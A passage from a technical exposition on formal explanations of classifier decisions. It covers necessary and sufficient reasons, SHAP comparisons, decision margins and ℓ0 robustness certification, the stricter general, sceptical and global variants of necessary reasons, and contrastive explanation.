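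The times show that complete lists are practical for tree classifiers of this size, but they provide little evidence about larger models. The slowest instance already took 193 seconds, and for Spambase the researchers kept only ten words per email because the method could not handle the full dataset. In 2021 Ignatiev and Marques-Silva applied a similar method to decision lists, which are ordered "if, else if" rules, and could usually list every reason.

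Other researchers have used the duality when one kind of reason is easier to find than the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a fast method for finding all the necessary reasons for a single decision tree's decision, and the sufficient reasons can then be computed from their hitting sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) studies neural networks that control a system step by step, and reports that using the duality to find a smallest sufficient reason is often faster than searching for one directly.

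### Necessary reasons and SHAP scores

The 2020 paper also compared necessary reasons with SHAP, one of the approximate methods mentioned at the start. SHAP scores each feature's contribution to a decision. With some features fixed at their actual values and the rest varying, it measures how the classifier's average output changes when one more feature is fixed. It combines these changes over all the sets of features that could already be fixed, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. In practice, SHAP usually estimates the scores from samples.

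The comparison used images of 784 pixels. One classifier separated real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes, with 80% accuracy on new images, and another separated 3s from 5s with 97% accuracy. For each of 100 random images, Ignatiev and colleagues collected the pixels in the 100 smallest necessary reasons. They took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP scores and measured how much the two sets overlapped. For real and fake digits, they collected 60 pixels on average and the overlap was 40%. For 3s and 5s, they collected 38 pixels and the overlap was 60%.

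Random choice among all 784 pixels would give overlaps of about 8% and 5%. These baselines are a little too low, since both methods should avoid pixels that the classifier never tests. The classifier for 3s and 5s had 50 trees with at most seven tests each, so it used at most 350 pixels, and random choice among those would give an overlap of at least 11%. The observed overlap of 60% is still well above that.

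On these two classifiers, pixels with high SHAP scores tended to appear in small necessary reasons. But a pixel with a high score may not belong to any necessary reason, and the overlap does not measure how the pixels group together. The necessary reasons were more informative. In one real image of a 6, many of the pixels that SHAP highlighted near the edge were necessary reasons of size one, so changing any one of them could make the classifier label the image as fake. The fakes sometimes had grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier had learned to use them to detect fakes.

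Marques-Silva, a co-author of the 2020 paper, later showed that even exact SHAP scores can rank an irrelevant feature first. In one of his examples, a classifier with four yes/no features returns 1 when feature 4 and exactly two of the other three are present, and 0 otherwise. An instance with all four features gets 0 because features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and feature 4 makes no difference. The only sufficient reason is {1, 2, 3}, and the necessary reasons are {1}, {2} and {3}. Yet feature 4 scores 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the score of about −0.12 for each of the other features. Feature 4 does affect the output when one of the other three is missing, and the SHAP average includes those cases.

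Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show that similar failures occur in models whose output is a number that varies smoothly with the inputs. They call a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. This standard assumes that a score should describe what can change the decision being explained. Someone who wants to know how a feature moves the average output may still find SHAP useful, but an applicant cannot use its scores to work out which features are safe to change.

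Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with 1 if the fixed features guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Luna's scores are about 0.53 for r, 0.20 for e, 0.12 each for g and w, and 0.03 for f. The ranking is reasonable, but it cannot be worked out from the scores that she still gets in if she loses both g and w but is rejected if she loses both e and g.

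Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, rating the similarity of their top five features from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0.0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The 2020 experiment found overlaps of 40% and 60%, but it used tree classifiers and compared dozens of pixels per image, so the digit result may not conflict with it. The 2026 program checked guarantees only against a sample of instances, so some of the disagreement between the scores may come from sets that would fail a full check.

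Estimation adds further errors. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), an average of 47% of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not have affected the decision. If the inputs vary independently, the exact SHAP score of such an input is zero, which suggests that sampling caused the error. Better sampling would not solve the whole problem, because *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard even for very simple classifiers. No score that always gets relevance right can therefore be easy to compute in general.

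## How many features can change before the decision does

The necessary reasons for a decision show which sets of features are safe to change. If fewer features change than the shortest necessary reason contains, the decision stays the same, whichever features they are. Once that many change, the decision might change too.

The Hamming distance between two instances is the number of features on which they differ. The number of features in a shortest necessary reason for the decision on x equals the Hamming distance from x to the nearest instance with a different decision.

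A shortest necessary reason has m features, and some change to exactly those features alters the decision. The changed instance is at distance m from x, so d, the distance to the nearest differently decided instance, is at most m.

The size m of a shortest necessary reason is at most d, the number of features on which x differs from a nearest instance with a different decision. Changing those d features can alter the decision, so some or all of them form a necessary reason, and a shortest one can be no larger.

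Therefore, changing m − 1 or fewer features never changes the decision, but some change to m features does. We can call m − 1 the decision's margin. The proof works for features with any number of values. If a classifier puts every instance in the same class, there are no necessary reasons, and m is infinite by convention.

Luna's margin is zero because {r} is a necessary reason. The first-time applicant who is otherwise like her has a margin of one because all five of that applicant's necessary reasons are pairs.

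We can sometimes bound m without a complete list of reasons. The size of any necessary reason is an upper bound. Sufficient reasons can give a lower bound, because a necessary reason must share a feature with each of them. For example, if no two of three sufficient reasons share a feature, m is at least 3.

### A majority of five

Suppose five people vote on a motion, which passes if at least three vote yes. If all five vote yes, any two can change their votes and the motion still passes, but a third change defeats it. Every trio of voters is therefore a necessary reason. If the motion passes with fewer yes votes, the necessary reasons are smaller.

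| Yes votes | Necessary reasons for passing | m | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | any three of the yes votes (10 reasons) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | any two of the yes votes (6 reasons) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | each yes vote by itself (3 reasons) | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the sufficient reasons are also the ten trios. Any two trios share a feature, so counting sufficient reasons that don't overlap gives a lower bound of only 1, while the true value is 3.

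The last row has no margin left, but neither of the two no votes appears in a necessary reason, so both of those voters can change their minds and the motion still passes. Luna also has no margin, but four pairs of her features can each be changed without changing the decision.

### Finding the shortest length

Checking sets one by one can take a lot of computation. Twenty features form 20 single-feature sets, 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, which is 1,350 sets in total. If the features are yes/no, each set gives one instance to check, but if each feature has ten values, there are 846,630 instances.

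Darwiche and Ji give a faster method for complete reasons in which the branches of each "or" share no features. We work outwards from the smallest parts:

- A single characteristic has length 1.
- The length of "A or B" is the length of A plus the length of B.
- The length of "A and B" is the smaller of the two lengths.

A part that is always true has infinite length, and one that is always false has length 0.

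The length is the smallest number of characteristics that the instance must lose to make the formula false. An "and" becomes false as soon as one part does, so its length is the smallest length among its parts. An "or" becomes false only when all its branches do. Because the branches share no features, no single loss can count toward falsifying two of them, so the length of the "or" is the sum of its branches' lengths.

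For example, suppose an instance has the characteristics a, b, c, d and e, and its complete reason is

(a or b) and (c or (d and e))

The length of "a or b" is 1 + 1 = 2. The length of "d and e" is 1, so the length of "c or (d and e)" is 1 + 1 = 2. The length of the whole formula is the smaller of these two lengths, so m = 2 and the decision survives any single change. The necessary reasons are {a, b}, {c, d} and {c, e}.

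The condition on "or" matters because the rules can overestimate the length, but never underestimate it, when branches overlap. This can make a decision look safer than it is. We could write Luna's complete reason as her four sufficient reasons joined by "or", but all four contain r, so losing r makes them all false. The rules would still give each of them length 1 and the whole formula length 4, as if she could safely lose any three characteristics. Her other formula, "r and (e or g) and (e or w) and (not-f or g or w)", meets the condition, and its length is the smallest of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which is 1.

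For decision trees and several other kinds of classifier, complete reasons in the required form can be computed in linear time. One pass through the formula then gives m, and Darwiche and Ji extend the method to list the shortest necessary reasons themselves.

### Robustness of compiled classifiers

Researchers who verify classifiers call the same number "robustness". *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) first compiles a classifier into a diagram that makes the same decisions but is easier to analyse. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of yes/no features that must flip to change it. In one of the thesis's examples, a student passes a test, and we might ask whether a few more wrong answers would have made them fail.

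In the diagrams that Shih uses, each node tests one feature and has a branch for each value, and every route ends in a yes or a no. To find m, we look for the route to the opposite decision that departs from the instance's own values at the fewest nodes. For Luna, that route leads to rejection and departs from her application once, at r. A program needs to evaluate each node only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram.

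In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) extended the measure from single decisions to whole classifiers by averaging m over every possible instance. Their algorithm starts with all the instances that receive a yes and removes those that a single flip could take outside the set, which have m = 1. Repeating this on the remaining set finds those with m = 2, and so on. In the five-person vote, the motion passes in 16 of the 32 possible results. The first round removes the ten with three yes votes, the second removes the five with four, and the third removes the unanimous one. The average is (10 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 16, or about 1.44. By symmetry, the average is the same for the results that defeat the motion.

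Shi and colleagues used this to compare two neural networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks had the same design and differed only in the random starting point of their training.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average m, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest m, all possible images | 27 | 13 |
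| Average m, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks have similar accuracy but differ much more in robustness. Darwiche (2020) points out in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* that changing the right 13 pixels or fewer is enough to reverse any decision of the second network. The averages over all 2^256 possible images exaggerate the practical difference, since most of those images look nothing like a digit. The gap is smaller on real test images, and changing a single pixel reversed the second network's decision on some of them.

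### Certificates for neural networks

Compiling a large neural network is often impractical, so other researchers test directly whether m exceeds a chosen number t. They try to prove that a network's decision on an image stays the same whenever at most t pixels change to any permitted values. This property, called ℓ0 robustness, holds exactly when no necessary reason has t or fewer pixels. A colour pixel counts as one feature, although it consists of three numbers.

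*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports exact results for changes to a single pixel. One network for handwritten digits kept its decision on 97 of 99 correctly classified images, and one for small colour photographs did so on 61 of 70.

Checking every set of pixels separately is infeasible for sets of more than two pixels. The program CoVerD instead chooses larger sets so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. A successful check on a larger set also covers the smaller sets inside it. If the check fails, CoVerD divides the larger set into smaller ones and checks those.

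To make these checks succeed more often, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use the limit on the number of changed pixels. For each other class, they find a weighted sum of the pixel values that is never higher than the correct class's lead over that class. They can then easily calculate how far changing t pixels could lower the sum, by adding up the t largest reductions that individual pixels could cause. In one of their small examples, the sum starts at 3.95 and its three inputs can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55, so changing two inputs can bring it down to −10.6 at worst. If the sum for every other class stays above zero, the decision is safe. If one doesn't, the decision may still be safe, because the sum can be lower than the network's actual lead.

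In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) certified decisions against changes to more pixels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Their program also divides the problem into cases by limiting how many of the changed pixels can lie outside a chosen region, so one calculation can cover many sets. One of their convolutional networks, with 3,604 neurons, correctly classified 94 of 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The results for those 94 images were as follows.

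| Pixels allowed to change | Certified | Known change reverses the decision | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 74 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 67 | 27 | 0 |
| 6 | 55 | 32 | 7 |

With five changed pixels, the certified share is 71%, and the program settled every case. The table also gives the exact value of m for some images. Ten images were safe with three changed pixels but not with four, so their shortest necessary reasons have four pixels. For another seven images, the shortest have five pixels.

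Across 11 small networks, a program by Deng and colleagues certified 641 of 740 decisions, proving that no change to five pixels would reverse them. The 740 exclude images for which the researchers already knew a change that reversed the decision. With those images included, the program certified about 61% of all correctly classified images. Colour photographs remain difficult. On a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs, the program certified only four of nine correctly classified images against changes to three pixels. Of the other five, four had decisions already known to be reversible, and the program left one unresolved.

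### Which features matter

Two decisions can have the same m but differ in how many sets of features are safe to change. The decision with the complete reason "(a or b) and (c or (d and e))" and a five-person vote with four yes votes both have five features and m = 2, but the first survives changes to seven of the ten pairs of features and the second to only four. m also gives every feature the same weight and doesn't distinguish a slight change in a value from an extreme one.

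Even a decision with a small m can have a very large safe set. One of Shih's case studies concerns a classifier that uses 24 yes/no features to judge whether a physics student has learned to solve problems about motion. In one positive assessment, five features had the value yes, and changing a single feature was enough to make the result negative, so the assessment had no margin. But two of the five could both change to no without affecting the result, and Shih verified that changing a feature from no to yes never turns a positive result negative in this classifier. The other three yes values therefore guarantee a positive result, whatever the values of the remaining 21 features.

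## Stricter definitions of a necessary reason

The necessary reasons in the previous sections guarantee only that some change to all their features alters the decision. This is enough to find safe sets and margins, but someone who wants a different decision also needs to know which new values would work. Several researchers have proposed stricter definitions, and most also use the name "necessary reason", so we will call the necessary reasons used so far "ordinary".

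### Necessary characteristics

Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason for the decision contains it. Luna's only necessary characteristic is r, her rich hometown. The first-time applicant who is otherwise like her has none, because all of that applicant's ordinary necessary reasons are pairs.

A necessary characteristic is therefore an ordinary necessary reason of size one. Darwiche and Hirth use "the necessary reason" differently, to mean the set of all the necessary characteristics, but only if that set is also the decision's sole sufficient reason. Luna has no necessary reason in this sense, since a rich hometown is not enough to get her admitted. In the tic-tac-toe example from the first section, the necessary reason is the pair of characteristics that forms the decision's only sufficient reason.

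When features have two values, changing one necessary characteristic and nothing else always changes the decision, as with any ordinary necessary reason. But changing several at once may not. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that returns yes when this formula is true:

(X and Y and Z) or (not-X and not-Y and Z)

An instance with X, Y and Z gets a yes, and its only sufficient reason is {X, Y, Z}. All three characteristics are necessary, and together they are the necessary reason. Changing X alone gives a no, but changing both X and Y gives a yes with a different sufficient reason, {not-X, not-Y, Z}. Darwiche and Hirth prove in general that if an instance loses a necessary characteristic and the decision stays the same, the old and new decisions have no sufficient reason in common.

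Changing every characteristic in the necessary reason may still leave the decision unchanged. Suppose we remove Z from the example, so that the classifier returns yes when X and Y are both present or both absent. For an instance with both X and Y, the necessary reason is {X, Y}, but changing both gives another yes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, object to the 2020 definition on these grounds. They add that the set of necessary characteristics may be empty, and conclude that it does not give people enough information to alter a decision.

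The guarantee for single changes also fails when features have more than two values. For the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 in the second section, an age of 40 or over is a necessary characteristic, but the result would still be yes if the person were 25.

### General necessary reasons

In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) solve this problem by letting a reason include several values of the same feature. An ordinary reason can include only the instance's own value, such as "blood type A", while a general reason can also include "blood type A or B" if that is true of the instance.

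They first define the general reason for a decision. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only statements of this kind, joined by "and" and "or". To calculate it, we again start from the formula for the class and quantify the instance's characteristics one by one, but with a simpler rule. For a characteristic "X = a" and a condition A, the new condition is

A and (A with X = a)

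An instance satisfies the new condition if it satisfies A now and would still satisfy A if its value of X were changed to a. The rule for complete reasons is stricter, because an instance whose value of X is not a must satisfy A at every value of X. If X has only two values, the rules agree, because a and the instance's current value are the only ones to check.

We can apply the new rule to the 42-year-old. The minimum BMI for a yes is 30 for people under 18, 27 from 18 to 39, and 25 from 40. Quantifying "40 or over" removes nobody, because everyone who gets a yes would also get one at that age. Quantifying "BMI from 27 to 30" removes the people under 18, who would get a no with a BMI in that interval. The general reason is what remains:

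(aged 18 or over, with a BMI of at least 27) or (aged 40 or over, with a BMI of at least 25)

Unlike the complete reason, this shows that the result would be the same at 25.

A general necessary reason is an "or" statement about several features, each part of which is true of the instance. Violating it means giving every feature in it a value that it does not list, while all other features stay the same. The statement must meet three conditions:

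- Every violation alters the decision.
- The statement is as strong as possible, so removing any of its values or features would break that guarantee.
- It is variable-minimal, which means that no other statement meeting the first two conditions uses only some of its features.

Ji and Darwiche prove that these statements are the variable-minimal prime implicates of the general reason.

### Lara's reasons

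Darwiche illustrates the definition with a classifier that diagnoses a disease from three features: diabetes, weight and blood type. It returns yes only for patients with diabetes, and for those patients the result depends on weight and blood type.

| Weight | Blood types that give a yes |
|---|---|
| over | A, B, AB, O |
| under | A, B, AB |
| normal | A, B |

A patient called Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, so her result is yes. The complete reason is "diabetes and (overweight or blood type A)", which gives two ordinary necessary reasons, {diabetes} and {overweight, blood type A}.

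The one way to violate {diabetes} changes the result to no, but only three of the six ways to violate {overweight, blood type A} change the result.

| Lara's new weight | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|
| under | yes | yes | no |
| normal | yes | no | no |

Lara's general reason is equivalent to the classifier's whole formula for yes, because no patient with a yes would lose it by becoming overweight or having blood type A. It gives three general necessary reasons:

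- diabetes
- overweight, or blood type A, B or AB
- underweight or overweight, or blood type A or B

To violate "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB", Lara must have type O and be either underweight or of normal weight. To violate "underweight or overweight, or blood type A or B", she must have type AB or O and be of normal weight. Each of these changes gives a no, and together they cover all three cells marked "no" in the table.

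We can build such a reason from any single change that reverses the decision. Suppose Lara would get a no if she were underweight with type O. Only this change violates the statement "normal weight or overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". We can remove "normal weight" from the statement, because normal weight with type O also gives a no. We cannot then remove B or AB, because an underweight patient with either type still gets a yes. This leaves Lara's second general necessary reason. The same steps work for every ordinary necessary reason, so a general one exists whenever an ordinary one does.

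Conversely, Ji and Darwiche prove that deleting every value other than the instance's own from a general necessary reason gives an ordinary one, and that doing this to all the general reasons produces every ordinary one. Lara's last two general reasons both become {overweight, blood type A} after this deletion. General and ordinary necessary reasons therefore use the same sets of features, so they give the same safe sets and the same margin.

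The extra detail can distinguish classifiers that ordinary reasons cannot. Ji and Darwiche describe a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, overweight and has blood type A. Two classifiers return yes for her, and in both cases her ordinary necessary reasons are {aged 55 or over} and {overweight, blood type A}. If her age stays the same, the first classifier would return no if she had a normal weight and type O, while the second would return no only if she were underweight with type B or AB.

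The same method refines sufficient reasons. One of Lara's ordinary sufficient reasons is {diabetes, blood type A}, and the general version is {diabetes, blood type A or B}. Her diagnosis therefore stays the same if her blood type changes from A to B, whatever her weight. The ordinary reason doesn't distinguish a change to type B from a change to any other blood type.

### What variable-minimality leaves out

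The 42-year-old has two general necessary reasons, "aged 18 or over" and "a BMI of at least 25". The general reason also implies a third statement:

aged 40 or over, or a BMI of at least 27

Every violation of this statement gives a no, but the statement is not variable-minimal, because it uses both features and another reason uses only one of them. Ji and Darwiche exclude such statements because some ways of violating them change more than necessary. For example, being 17 with a BMI of 26 violates the statement, but being 17 alone is enough for a no.

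Excluding the statement has a drawback, because some of its violations are not wasteful. Changing the age from 42 to 25 and the BMI from 28 to 26 gives a no, while either change alone gives a yes. Neither general necessary reason covers this combined change, because a 25-year-old with a BMI of 26 still meets both. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that joining all the general necessary reasons with "and" can give a weaker condition than the general reason.

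A general necessary reason therefore gives feature changes that are certain to alter the decision, but a complete list of these reasons may omit other changes that would alter it. Finding every such change requires the general reason itself.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) also replaces single values with sets of values, but its contrastive explanations do this for the features outside the explanation. Such an explanation still guarantees only that some change alters the decision, and the same sets of features qualify as with single values.

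### Sceptical necessary reasons

Amgoud and Cooper keep single values and strengthen the guarantee. They define a sceptical necessary reason as a set of the instance's characteristics such that changing all of them and nothing else alters the decision, whatever their new values. The set need not be minimal.

Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity.

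| Temperature | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | beach | beach | beach |
| mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier chooses the mountain. {mild} is a sceptical necessary reason, because the classifier would choose the beach on a hot day and the cinema on a freezing day. {climbing} is another, because it would choose the cinema if the friend liked reading or skiing instead. But {mild, climbing} is not, because it would still choose the mountain on a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing.

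On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema. Freezing weather alone does not guarantee this choice, because skiers go to the mountain. A friend who likes reading does not guarantee it either, because everyone goes to the beach on hot days. The complete reason is therefore "freezing and reading", and the ordinary necessary reasons are {freezing} and {reading}.

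Neither is sceptical, because the friends would still go to the cinema if the day were mild, or if the friend liked climbing. The pair {freezing, reading} fails too, because they would also go to the cinema on a mild day with a skier. There are no other sets, so this decision has no sceptical necessary reason.

With yes/no features, each set of characteristics can be changed in only one way, so every ordinary necessary reason is also sceptical. Each additional value a feature can take adds more possible changes, all of which must change the decision. This requirement is especially hard to meet with numeric features, because a small change often leaves the decision the same. The 42-year-old has no sceptical necessary reason, because the decision would still be yes at age 25, with a BMI of 35, or with both.

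### Whether a possible change is useful

Amgoud and Cooper also object that an ordinary necessary reason is "of no use to a human user" when features have more than two values, because it guarantees that some change will alter the decision without specifying which one. On the freezing day, for example, {freezing} correctly identifies temperature as a feature that could change the outing, but it does not show whether a mild day or a hot one would do so.

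This conclusion is too strong for someone who wants to know which features can safely change, since ordinary necessary reasons are enough to answer that. From {freezing} and {reading} we can infer that changing either the temperature or the activity could prevent the cinema trip. Sceptical reasons cannot support this inference, because the decision has none even though no feature is safe to change.

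The objection is fair when someone wants a different decision, but general necessary reasons appear to meet it. Amgoud and Cooper do not discuss them, so we can test this reply on their own example. The classifier chooses the cinema when this condition holds:

(freezing and (reading or climbing)) or (mild and (reading or skiing))

We find the general reason for the freezing day with a reader in two steps:

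- Quantifying "freezing" keeps only the cinema trips that would still be cinema trips on a freezing day. This removes the mild day with a skier, which would become a trip to the mountain.
- Quantifying "reading" keeps only the trips that would still be to the cinema if the friend liked reading. This removes nothing more.

Three combinations remain: freezing with reading, freezing with climbing, and mild with reading. As clauses joined by "and", the general reason is

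(freezing or mild) and (reading or climbing) and (freezing or reading)

The clause "freezing or reading" uses both features, so it is not variable-minimal. The general necessary reasons are the other two:

- The temperature is freezing or mild.
- The activity is reading or climbing.

Only a hot day violates the statement about temperature, and it changes the decision to the beach. The statement about activity is false only if the friend prefers skiing, which changes the decision to the mountain. Every violation therefore changes the decision, and each reason rules out the values that would not change it. The reply thus works in the case where sceptical reasons do not exist.

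(For larger examples, writing the general reason as clauses may not reveal all its prime implicates. Ji and Darwiche find the rest by combining pairs of clauses. From "freezing or mild, or P" and "freezing or hot, or Q", for instance, we can derive "freezing, or P, or Q", because freezing is the only temperature that both clauses allow.)

The excluded clause, "freezing or reading", also shows that the guarantee can fail without variable-minimality. A mild day with a skier violates this clause but still gives the cinema. A mild day with a climber gives the mountain, although neither change would be enough by itself, and no general necessary reason covers that combination. General necessary reasons still meet Amgoud and Cooper's request, because they specify some changes that work, even if the list is incomplete.

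Their framework rules out this solution because one of its axioms requires a necessary reason to be part of the instance. "Freezing or mild" is true of a freezing day but is not one of its characteristics. Ji and Darwiche had already pointed out that an earlier axiom of this kind excludes sets of values. So a definition can require every violation to change the decision and still provide a reason for every decision, as long as reasons can include more than the instance's own values.

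### Global necessary reasons

The definitions so far all explain the decision on one instance. A global necessary reason instead applies to every instance in a class.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, call a characteristic core to a class if every instance of the class has it. They use a simpler admissions classifier than Luna's, with four yes/no features: passing the exam, applying for the first time, work experience and good grades. It admits everyone who passed the exam except first-time applicants with neither good grades nor work experience. Passing the exam is core to admission, and no characteristic is core to rejection. Good grades make a difference to some applicants, but they are not core to admission, because others get in without them.

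Amgoud and Cooper define a global necessary reason as any non-empty set of core characteristics. An instance that lacks one of them cannot belong to the class. This guarantee is stronger than that of a sceptical reason because it holds whatever else changes. In the outing example, a hot day is core to the beach, so if the day is not hot, no choice of activity can restore the beach trip. By contrast, Luna can lose her place by losing r and regain it by becoming a first-time applicant.

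Many classes have no core characteristics, including the mountain, the cinema, and admission in Luna's program. Although Luna needs r, April was admitted without it. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that no method can always give a non-empty explanation while using only core characteristics.

Diabetes is a core characteristic of the class "yes" in Lara's example, so {diabetes} is an ordinary, a sceptical and a global necessary reason. Ordinary necessary reasons that consist of core characteristics are always sceptical, but others may not be, even when the class has a core characteristic. Lara's other ordinary reason, {overweight, blood type A}, is not sceptical, because three of the six ways to violate it leave the diagnosis unchanged. Amgoud and Cooper's claim that ordinary necessary reasons are sceptical whenever core characteristics exist is therefore not true in general.

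The abbreviation "GNR" can also cause confusion, because it stands for "general necessary reason" in Ji and Darwiche's paper and "global necessary reason" in Amgoud and Cooper's.

A class can have necessary conditions even if it has no core characteristics. In Luna's program, the prime implicate "f or r" is a necessary condition for admission, although neither f nor r is core. Marques-Silva connects such prime implicates with what other researchers call counterexamples, and notes that they do not have to fit any particular instance. Here "not-f and not-r" is a counterexample to admission, because everyone who lacks both f and r is rejected.

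### Conditions that relate features to each other

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, define global necessary reasons more broadly, for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. A condition consists of statements joined by "and", each giving the value of one feature or specifying that two features have equal or different values. It is a global necessary reason for a class if every instance of the class satisfies it.

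This helps with Darwiche and Hirth's example, where the classifier returns yes for two instances, one with X, Y and Z and one with only Z. Z is the only core characteristic. In the richer language, "Z is present, and X equals Y" is also a global necessary reason, and it describes exactly those two instances.

Calautti and colleagues leave out general "or" statements because unlimited use of "or" would let an explanation list every instance of the class, which would be exact but too long to use. In Luna's program, the condition "f or r" holds for all 12 admissible profiles, but the restricted language cannot express it. The only statements it can express that hold for all 12 are trivially true, so the only global necessary reason left is the empty condition, which is uninformative because every applicant meets it.

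Since a class can have many global necessary reasons, Calautti and colleagues look for the minimal ones. "Minimal" here does not mean "shortest". It describes a condition that fits the class as tightly as possible, and they consider two ways to measure this:

- No other global necessary reason holds for fewer instances.
- No other global necessary reason holds for only some of the same instances and for no others.

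They prove that the two measures always agree. A condition that passes the first test clearly passes the second. For the other direction, suppose that C passes the second test but another global necessary reason, D, holds for fewer instances. Every instance of the class satisfies both, so "C and D" is also a global necessary reason. It holds only for instances that satisfy C, but not for all of them, because it cannot hold for more instances than D does. C therefore fails the second test, which contradicts the assumption. Similar reasoning shows that all the minimal conditions for a class hold for the same instances, even if their wording differs.

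The proof requires that any two conditions can be joined with "and". This also makes minimal conditions easy to construct, because we can test each simple statement separately and join all those that hold throughout the class. With 20 features, there are 420 statements to test, excluding trivial and duplicate ones.

The tests are harder for some classifiers than for others. Calautti and colleagues obtained the following results for checking whether a condition is a global necessary reason and whether it is a minimal one.

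| Classifier | Global necessary reason | Minimal global necessary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a weighted sum compared with a threshold) | logarithmic memory | logarithmic memory |
| Decision tree | logarithmic memory | logarithmic memory |
| Binary decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| Multilayer neural network | co-NP-complete | DP-complete |

"Logarithmic memory" means working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. NL is the corresponding class for programs that may guess. All problems in NL can be solved in polynomial time, so a program can find a minimal condition in polynomial time for any of the first three kinds of classifier. For a decision tree, it needs to examine only the branches that lead to the class.

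For a neural network, one instance that belongs to the class but fails the condition is enough to show that the condition is not necessary. Such an instance is easy to check but may be hard to find among exponentially many candidates, and this co-NP-complete problem has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Checking minimality also requires showing that some instance of the class violates each statement that the condition does not already imply. Problems that combine these two tasks, ruling out counterexamples and showing that they exist, belong to the complexity class DP. Calautti and colleagues suggest using solvers for neural networks but leave experiments to future work.

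They also point out that Bassan, Amir and Katz used "global necessary reason" differently in 2024, to mean a feature whose change alters the decision on every instance, whatever its class. Diabetes is core to a yes in Lara's example, but it does not meet this definition because a patient of normal weight with type O gets a no with or without diabetes.

### The definitions side by side

The table compares the main definitions, excluding classifiers that put every instance in the same class. A change violates a condition on a whole class if it makes the condition false.

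| Notion | Always exists? | Which violations alter the decision? | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary characteristic (2020) | no | every one if the feature has two values, otherwise at least one | one instance |
| The necessary reason (2020) | no, only when there is a single sufficient reason | possibly none, if all its characteristics change together | one instance |
| Ordinary necessary reason | yes | at least one | one instance |
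| General necessary reason | yes | every one | one instance |
| Sceptical necessary reason | no | every one | one instance |
| Global necessary reason, as a set of core characteristics | no | every one, whatever else changes | a class |
| Global necessary reason, as a condition on values and equalities | yes, but it may be empty | every one, whatever else changes | a class |

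## How necessary reasons relate to contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues took the name "contrastive explanation" from research on how people explain events to each other, where it means an answer to a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened (P) the "fact" and the alternative (Q) the "foil".

### Why this rather than that

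An answer can explain an event relative to one foil, or contrasting alternative, but not another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because it would have been a reason to do either.

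An answer must therefore cite a difference between the two cases. Lipton, as quoted in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), says this difference consists of a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of the foil. He illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with two men, Smith and Jones. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of the disease, but only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

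Lipton argues that Jones is a stand-in, used because we can't observe Smith as he would have been without paresis. With a classifier, we can observe the counterfactual case by running it on a changed instance. The formal definition therefore compares an instance only with altered versions of itself and keeps everything outside the necessary reason fixed, much as Lipton's questions hold fixed whatever the two cases share.

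The definition can still explain why a classifier decides differently about two applicants. By the survival criterion, the features on which they differ must contain a necessary reason. For example, the classifier rejects an applicant who is like Luna except that they failed the exam and do not come from a rich hometown. The two differ on e and r, and {r} is the only one of Luna's necessary reasons inside {e, r}, so her hometown explains the different decisions.

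The formal definition drops the specific foil. It requires only that the class change, so it contrasts P with "not P". This loses nothing when there are two classes, since "not admitted" can only mean "rejected", but with more classes "not P" may be far too broad. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good explanation if he might have drunk nothing, but not if he might have drunk tea.

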